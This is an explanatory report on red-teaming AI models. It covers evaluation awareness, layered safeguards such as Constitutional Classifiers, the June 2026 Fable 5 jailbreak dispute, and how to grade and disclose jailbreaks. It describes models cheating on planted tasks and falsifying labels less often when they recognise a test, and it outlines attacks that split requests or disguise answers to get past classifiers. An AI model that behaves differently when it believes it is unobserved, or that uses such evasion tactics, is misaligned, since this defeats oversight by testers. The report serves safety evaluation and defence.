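All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. The simplest way to check whether it recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

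These rates of test recognition are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's recognition of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning may become harder to read as training continues. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, so a lower rate in a later model would be hard to interpret.

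Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors.

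Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so a careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking of the models.

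A third way is to look at a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Anthropic also looks for signs that recognition influenced a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared with Apollo's because they count only cases where recognition seems to have affected a decision.

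### Making tests more realistic

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by building a test from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given its models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each redo it. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

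The simulation was fairly convincing. When asked to pick the real turn from a pair, a judge model chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The 9.6% rate is far below those Apollo saw, but the tasks were very different.

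OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had shown signs of recognition. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Recognition that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unwritten recognition might. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one task in 18,000, but this applies only to coding tasks like those of OpenAI's staff and to plans that the monitor would notice.

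### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test usually makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have the first without the second.

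Whether a model recognizes a test matters less for some tests than for others. A tester who sends a jailbreak through an ordinary customer account may send the same text as a criminal, in which case the model can't tell them apart and any suspicion of a test would apply equally to both. Recognition is a more serious problem in tests of an agent's choices, because a simulated company contains many small signs that it isn't real.

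Evidence on the other side includes experiments that suppress a model's recognition of tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference, the experiment shows that the technique can work but not that ordinary models need it. However, Li and colleagues cite several other experiments, including Anthropic's on its own models, in which changing the internal signs of recognition also changed safety-relevant behaviour.

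The clearest recent case is a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2 (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*), which gave the model a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Being tested may not have affected Fable 5.1's behaviour, or the model may already have recognised the test without the line.

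These figures come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But a second finding supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks with planted temptations, though the two models seemed to exploit accidental flaws in other tasks about equally. A developer who used only planted temptations would have overestimated the improvement.

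Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the 60 attacks make it look more dangerous than it is. The Institute is still investigating this. It points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is being tested can still do real damage.

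The effect of recognising a test evidently differs between models, even between two versions released close together, so testers need to measure it each time. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing how often recognition influences a choice but giving little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. A tester can get a rough estimate by running the same test with and without a line that reveals it is a test, as peralice did.

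A tester can also recalculate the upper bound on the failure rate without the runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test. If 1,000 runs show no failure but the model mentions a test in 50.6% of them, 494 remain, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The increase is small, but the new bound is reliable only if the model didn't recognise the test in those 494 runs.

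## Combining several safeguards and testing the combination

A developer who can't prove that any one safeguard will hold can combine several, so that each stops some attacks that the others miss. This is called defence in depth. Single safeguards have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they attacked.

Other industries combined safeguards long before AI. Nuclear plants need reliable equipment, but as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, they also need ways to detect faults and emergency plans for when equipment fails. Aviation investigators often use the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. How much protection a second or third AI safeguard adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first.

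### The layers and how they fail

| Layer | What it does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The model answers when the same request comes in an unfamiliar form |
| Input classifier | Checks the request before the model answers | The request, or each part of it, looks harmless |
| Output classifier | Checks the answer as the model writes it | The answer is in a code that makes sense only beside the request |
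| Reasoning monitor | Has a second model think through the exchange before deciding | It is too slow and expensive for all traffic, so it sees only what a cheaper filter passes on |
| Probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | The input is unlike the probe's training data, for example much longer |
| Account checks | Establish who a user is before giving access | The attacker uses a stolen or borrowed account |
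| Monitoring across requests | Looks for patterns in an account's history | The attacker spreads the work over many accounts |
| Response after release | Has staff investigate, close accounts and update classifiers | The attacker already has what they wanted |

An attacker can reword a message until it gets past a classifier, but rewording doesn't help with an identity check. Safeguards based on the person or account are therefore likely to fail for different reasons than those based on text.

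### Multiplying the miss rates

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual estimate comes from multiplication. If layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

$$\prod_i m_i$$

For three layers that miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks, this gives $0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or 0.1%.

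Independence means that an attack that passes the first layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the second. Suppose instead that 60% of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the second, and 50% of those pass the third:

| | Attacks sent | Past the first layer | Past the second | Past the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Dependent layers | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

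The total is now 3%, thirty times higher. A tester who tried each layer alone would measure 10%, 20% and 5% in both cases and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If the layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that passes both is

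$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}$. For the first two layers in the example, $s_1$ is 0.3 and $s_2$ is 0.4, so the share comes to $0.02 + 0.12\rho$. A correlation of one third is enough to raise the result from 2% to 6%.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Correlations of that size are common between AI judges. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.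 Pairing judges from different companies brought little or no improvement.

The rules probably helped because they work differently from a language model. But on a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for, they missed 53%, and someone who has read the rules can word a harmful action to avoid them all. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in Yang's test, so its figures don't measure how well they would work against a determined attacker.

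Shared training data is one likely cause of overlapping failures. If two classifiers learned from the same collection of jailbreaks and it contained no verse, both may miss a harmful request in verse. Another likely cause is that developers often make a classifier by retraining a model related to the one it protects, so text that misleads one may mislead the other. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 224 programming problems in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as combining independent programs would have.

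Some cases are also hard for every judge, whatever its training. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured, and the cause of the rest is uncertain.

An attacker who searches for a successful attack makes the layers' failures more dependent on each other. They can find a version that passes one layer, then keep changing it until it passes the next as well. The finished attack passes every layer because the attacker selected it to do so, even if ordinary attacks rarely would.

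### Testing layers singly, in pairs and together

A tester can measure the dependence in four steps:

1. Attack each layer alone, with attacks designed for that layer.
2. Save the attacks and send each one to every layer, recording all the verdicts even if the first layer would have blocked it. This shows which pairs miss the same inputs.
3. Attack the complete system, with the layers in the order they will have in the product.
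4. Remove one layer at a time and attack again, to see what each adds to the rest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed carried out the first three steps with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With no added safeguards, their main attack program succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, cut the success rate to 3%. The other six, tested one at a time, left it between 65% and 75%.

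The researchers then removed the strong classifier and tested the other six layers together. Multiplying the attack success rates against each layer would predict that about 14% of attacks get through. A more careful forecast, which counts only the requests on which the attacker had beaten all six layers separately, is 47%. When the researchers attacked the combined layers, 57% of attacks succeeded. That was better than the 65% for the best of the six layers alone, but the improvement was less than half of what the more careful forecast predicted. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

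The second step helps explain why. On 800 shared attack prompts, four of the seven layers almost never changed the outcome. One of these, a filter that looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt that carried a string of odd tokens like those GCG produces, but none of the prompts in fluent English. Two layers that do nothing appear perfectly correlated, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

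A layer's strength also depends on the attack. The strong classifier let through 19% of attacks from a second program with a thirtieth of the search budget, compared with 3% from the first. These are old, small models and mostly weak safeguards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products. But the six layers also did worse than forecast on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. They let through 6.3% of attacks rather than the predicted 1.3%.

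Testing the whole system takes more attacks than testing its parts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 attacks without a single success to support a claim that at most 0.1% of attacks succeed, whereas a few hundred attacks on each layer are enough to roughly estimate miss rates of 5% to 20%. Multiplying the layers' miss rates can't replace the larger test, even though it requires fewer attacks.

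### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of a layered system in commercial use. Its Constitutional Classifiers check the inputs and outputs of a Claude model. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers train the classifiers. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another automated process adds new attacks. They also include a large pool of ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn to allow them.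 Finally, they train smaller or similar-sized Claude models to recognise the forbidden content. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in automated tests with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, adding classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. The prompts included kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data, but they were fixed in advance, so the more important evidence comes from tests by people who could adapt their attacks.

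The first human test was a bounty programme on an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None showed answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine showed answers to more than six.

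This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to release. Many of the best reports relied on weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned marks through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because of a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed that error.

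Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the testers' prompts to see what each layer added:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without protection is low, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer counted. The output classifier stopped three quarters of what the input classifier had let through. It might have looked much more important if it had been tested before the input classifier, so a table like this doesn't rank the layers by importance.

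In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a system protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a combined 3,700 hours or so, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used one it judged to be borderline. The trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which an attacker without expertise couldn't easily judge. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the week in response to the attacks it saw.

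### The two-stage successor

Further testing revealed more weaknesses. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. These tricks made the answers worse. Two attacks that used both cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the difference between the two suggests that a better disguise could reduce the quality of the answers less.

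In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) respond with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they built a two-stage system. A probe of the model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra compute, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The probe can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself.

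The probe also improved accuracy. It was trained on the same kind of data as the separate classifiers, but its scores agreed with theirs less than the classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, much as adding Yang's rules to a judge helped more than adding a second judge.

The team tested four designs with paid human testers. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that answered more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

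| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the old design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

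Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Four of the 13 attacks on the old design had obtained answers to all eight questions.

The final design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is the most robust. If it were as weak as the two-classifier design, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as weak as the old design, the chance would have been about 12%. These estimates treat the other designs' measured rates as exact and the attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation when it protects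 Claude Opus 4.

That page also reports an 87% fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the small 2025 sample. Compared with the old design in the same table, the rate fell by about a third, and two of the other designs had even lower rates.

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage classifier design, but according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The human trials are therefore limited evidence that a design has no universal jailbreak. The paper doesn't report a similar expert attack on the final design.

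Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that passed only uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error margins were wide. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. None of the changes did much to stop adaptive attacks.

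Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason for caution. One of their probes of internal activity caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those reworked by an attack program, though the probe was much simpler than Anthropic's and the model much weaker. Still, in November 2026 *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* described probes as less accurate on their own than classifiers built from language models, which is why developers usually pair the two.

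### Monitoring accounts across many requests

A classifier that judges each exchange separately gives an attacker a fresh chance every time. Monitoring across requests reduces that advantage, because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and the failures leave a record. In its 2025 account, Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

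Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, each failure raises a flag, and the company closes an account after 20 flags. An attacker with one account has an 18% chance of succeeding before it closes ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). With five accounts the chance is 63%, so the monitoring is much stronger when new accounts are hard to open. It is much weaker against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one attempt.

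A fixed limit would also catch legitimate users. A toxicologist whose questions raise a flag 2% of the time would reach 20 flags after about 1,000 requests. Staff therefore need to look at what the person was asking before closing the account.

Monitoring can also detect a project that someone has divided into harmless-looking questions, if the questions come from one account. Tests of single exchanges can't measure this. A red team would have to use realistic accounts over days or weeks, with the company's investigators working as usual, and record how much it obtained before anyone stopped it. The published trials of Constitutional Classifiers didn't do this, so they may understate how well the complete service resists attack.

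### Hiding which layer blocked a request

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that attackers can defeat a layered system in stages. They mainly recommend denying attackers information. Refusals should look the same whether they come from the model or a classifier; developers could, for example, have the model write both. The system should run every stage even after one has blocked a request, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked it. Developers should also restrict access to their safeguard models and closely related models, and train the safeguard models on private data so that they differ from public ones.

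When all refusals look the same, legitimate users can't tell whether to reword a question or apply for special access. Testers also need to know which layer acted, so developers should record this internally even if the reply doesn't show it.

### What extra layers cost

Each layer also blocks some legitimate requests. If three layers each block 0.5% of them independently, together they block $1 - 0.995^3$, or about 1.5%. If they all block the same requests, the total stays at 0.5%. Layers that overlap in this way inconvenience fewer legitimate users, but they provide less protection if they also catch the same attacks.

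False alarms also need testing on the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts to each of their seven layers separately, and 60 were refused by at least one layer. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change what the model sees, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone.

Safeguards that rarely intervene on average can still often interrupt people in one profession. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at its launch in June, but those sessions were concentrated in a few fields. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring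 dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. After such a change, a developer should repeat not only the over-refusal tests described earlier but also its attacks, because looser settings may let more harmful requests through.

Computing costs have become a weaker objection now that a probe can screen most traffic, but privacy is harder to deal with. To monitor an account over weeks, a company has to keep its users' conversations, or at least a record of which safeguards they triggered, and link them to a person. The records could leak, and some customers won't accept a service that keeps them. The company can store only flagged exchanges and delete them after a fixed period, but then it may have no record of an attacker who slowly asks a series of questions that each look harmless.

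### Whether many layers breed false confidence

Critics of layering worry that a long list of safeguards reassures people more than it should, and the results from Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer system support that worry. Someone told only that the model had seven layers would probably not guess that one of them, a strong classifier, provided nearly all the protection. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the classifier alone and 2% of the time against the full system, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the other six layers raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

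A better layer can also look like progress without improving the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule-based layer, which cut that layer's miss rate by a fifth. But the rules combined with any three judges caught no more than before, because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules caught.

The number of layers is also a poor guide to how two products compare. All four commercial systems in FAR.AI's study blocked some requests before the model answered, but a random search could find universal jailbreaks for only two of them.

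A second layer still reduces the number of successful attacks whenever it stops any that the first lets through, even if their failures are strongly correlated. In Anthropic's test, two classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5%. A developer can avoid most of the false confidence that comes from counting layers by publishing the result for the complete system and crediting each layer only with the attacks it stops when added to the others. Relaxing one layer in the expectation that another will stop the additional attacks is safe only if someone has tested the other layer on those attacks.

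Safeguards added after release deserve the same scrutiny. After the June 2026 dispute over a technique used on Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

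### Open-weight models

Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't check their account, monitor their history or withdraw the copy. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can train it away. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse because the user would have to find the material and teach it to the model.

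A business that builds a product on an open-weight model can add classifiers and account checks. These can help prevent customers from misusing the product, but they don't affect someone who runs the same model at home. A red team should therefore test the two cases separately. It can attack the product with all its layers in place, but it should test the public weights with the model's safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

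Publishing a safeguard model's weights gives a free classifier to businesses that can't afford to train their own, and it lets researchers examine the model for faults. But it also gives attackers a copy to practise on, where their failed attempts don't set off alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise against releasing the safeguards that protect a live system.

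## Grading, reporting and fixing failures, and deciding on release

When a red team finishes, the developer has a list of failures and can't fix them all at once. It has to decide which are urgent, whom to tell, what to change, and whether to release the product in the meantime. Companies and governments had no agreed way to make these decisions in June 2026, when one reported jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks.

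### How serious is a finding?

Five questions cover most of what makes one finding more serious than another:

| Question | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it work in fresh sessions? | Once in hundreds | Most of the time |
| How much does it unlock? | One request | Most requests in a field |
| What skill and money does it take? | Weeks of expert work | Pasting a message from a public forum |
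| How bad is the result? | An insulting joke | Practical help with a weapon |
| What does it add to what is freely available? | Nothing a weaker model can't supply | Something the attacker couldn't get elsewhere |

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponization is how easily an attacker can turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Graders add the four scores and use the total to assign a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and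 the jailbreak is assigned level 0.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it just before then could have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would add nothing. Grades can also rise with time, because a technique scores zero for discoverability while a researcher keeps it confidential but gets the full score once someone posts it.

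Adding the scores can hide an extreme result. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, although the first might expose a critical flaw in software that millions of companies run. Anthropic therefore treats the total as a minimum. Graders can raise the level for a case like this, or for a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, but can't lower it. This limits a developer's ability to downplay a bad result, but it doesn't help if the developer wrongly scores the capability gain as zero.

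*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar axes but adds depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a conversation or a long task by an agent. The difference appears to matter, because CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours but took days to extend it to the work of agents.

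### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials two days later about a report on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited only a "national security threat".

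A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An unnamed official told Axios that other models posed no such threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export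 controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, gave the fullest explanation on the record at a House hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required.

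Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a narrow, non-universal jailbreak and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic then tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker ones, such as GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

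Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report and disputed that it described a bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work, and thinks a model that stopped doing it would be worse at defence. Anthropic had given her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

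Others objected to the procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for acting on a third party's claim, without published criteria or notice. Export control specialists told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely, which the export rules don't cover, so the department may have lacked the authority. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking it to lift the restrictions.

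### What grade the finding deserved

The grade depends almost entirely on capability gain. If weaker models could do everything the technique made Fable 5 do, the gain is zero and the finding is level 0 on Anthropic's scale. If the technique "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model, as Fox Business reported, the finding belongs near the top of the scale.

Anthropic's retests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless. They say less about what else the technique could do, because less capable models can often find flaws that are already known or were planted for a test. A better check would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find but less capable models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities of this kind, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The government doesn't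 appear to have published a technical account that contradicts this. The public evidence suggests that the finding was minor and the response was disproportionate, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

The incident was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused one request and then did much the same work under another description, but the work was ordinary. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A developer with a wide margin will receive many reports like this, and treating each as an emergency would give companies a reason to make their safeguards less cautious.

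The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added the classifier against Amazon's technique and promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, provide staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. They add that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month, also at the government's request.

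### Whom to tell, and how much

Software security has a long-established practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix it, and the details then become public. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988.

The practice transfers only in part, because there may be no specific patch for a jailbreak. CSET notes that data shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often harder to pin down than a programmer's mistake but can still be easy to exploit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says developers may never fully stop prompt injection, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). Programmers can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, by keeping commands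 separate from data, but language models have no such separation.

One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. If the finder tells only one company, the others remain exposed, and if the finder publishes after that company's fix, attackers can use the method on the rest. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Working prompts may therefore have to stay private long after a fix, and a sensible division looks like this:

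| Recipient | Send | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full prompts, dates, model version, settings, success rate, and enough output to prove the harm | Dangerous detail beyond what the proof needs |
| Other developers whose models may fail | The method, so they can test their own systems | The first developer's confidential information |
| A government body that can test it | Severity, affected systems and progress on a fix, with the method if it will repeat the test | Users' private data |
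| The public, after a fix or a fixed delay | The kind of attack, what it achieved and how long the repair took | Working prompts and harmful answers |

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a description of a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI (then called xAI) gives for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but the only response was automated. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both required researchers to apply and to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred researchers from discussing even fixed problems without its consent.

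Testers also take a legal risk, since trying to get harmful answers breaks most companies' usage policies. Many companies promise not to pursue researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but it is often unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks. A record of a dangerous flaw could also help someone sue the company, which gives it a reason to leave a report unanswered.

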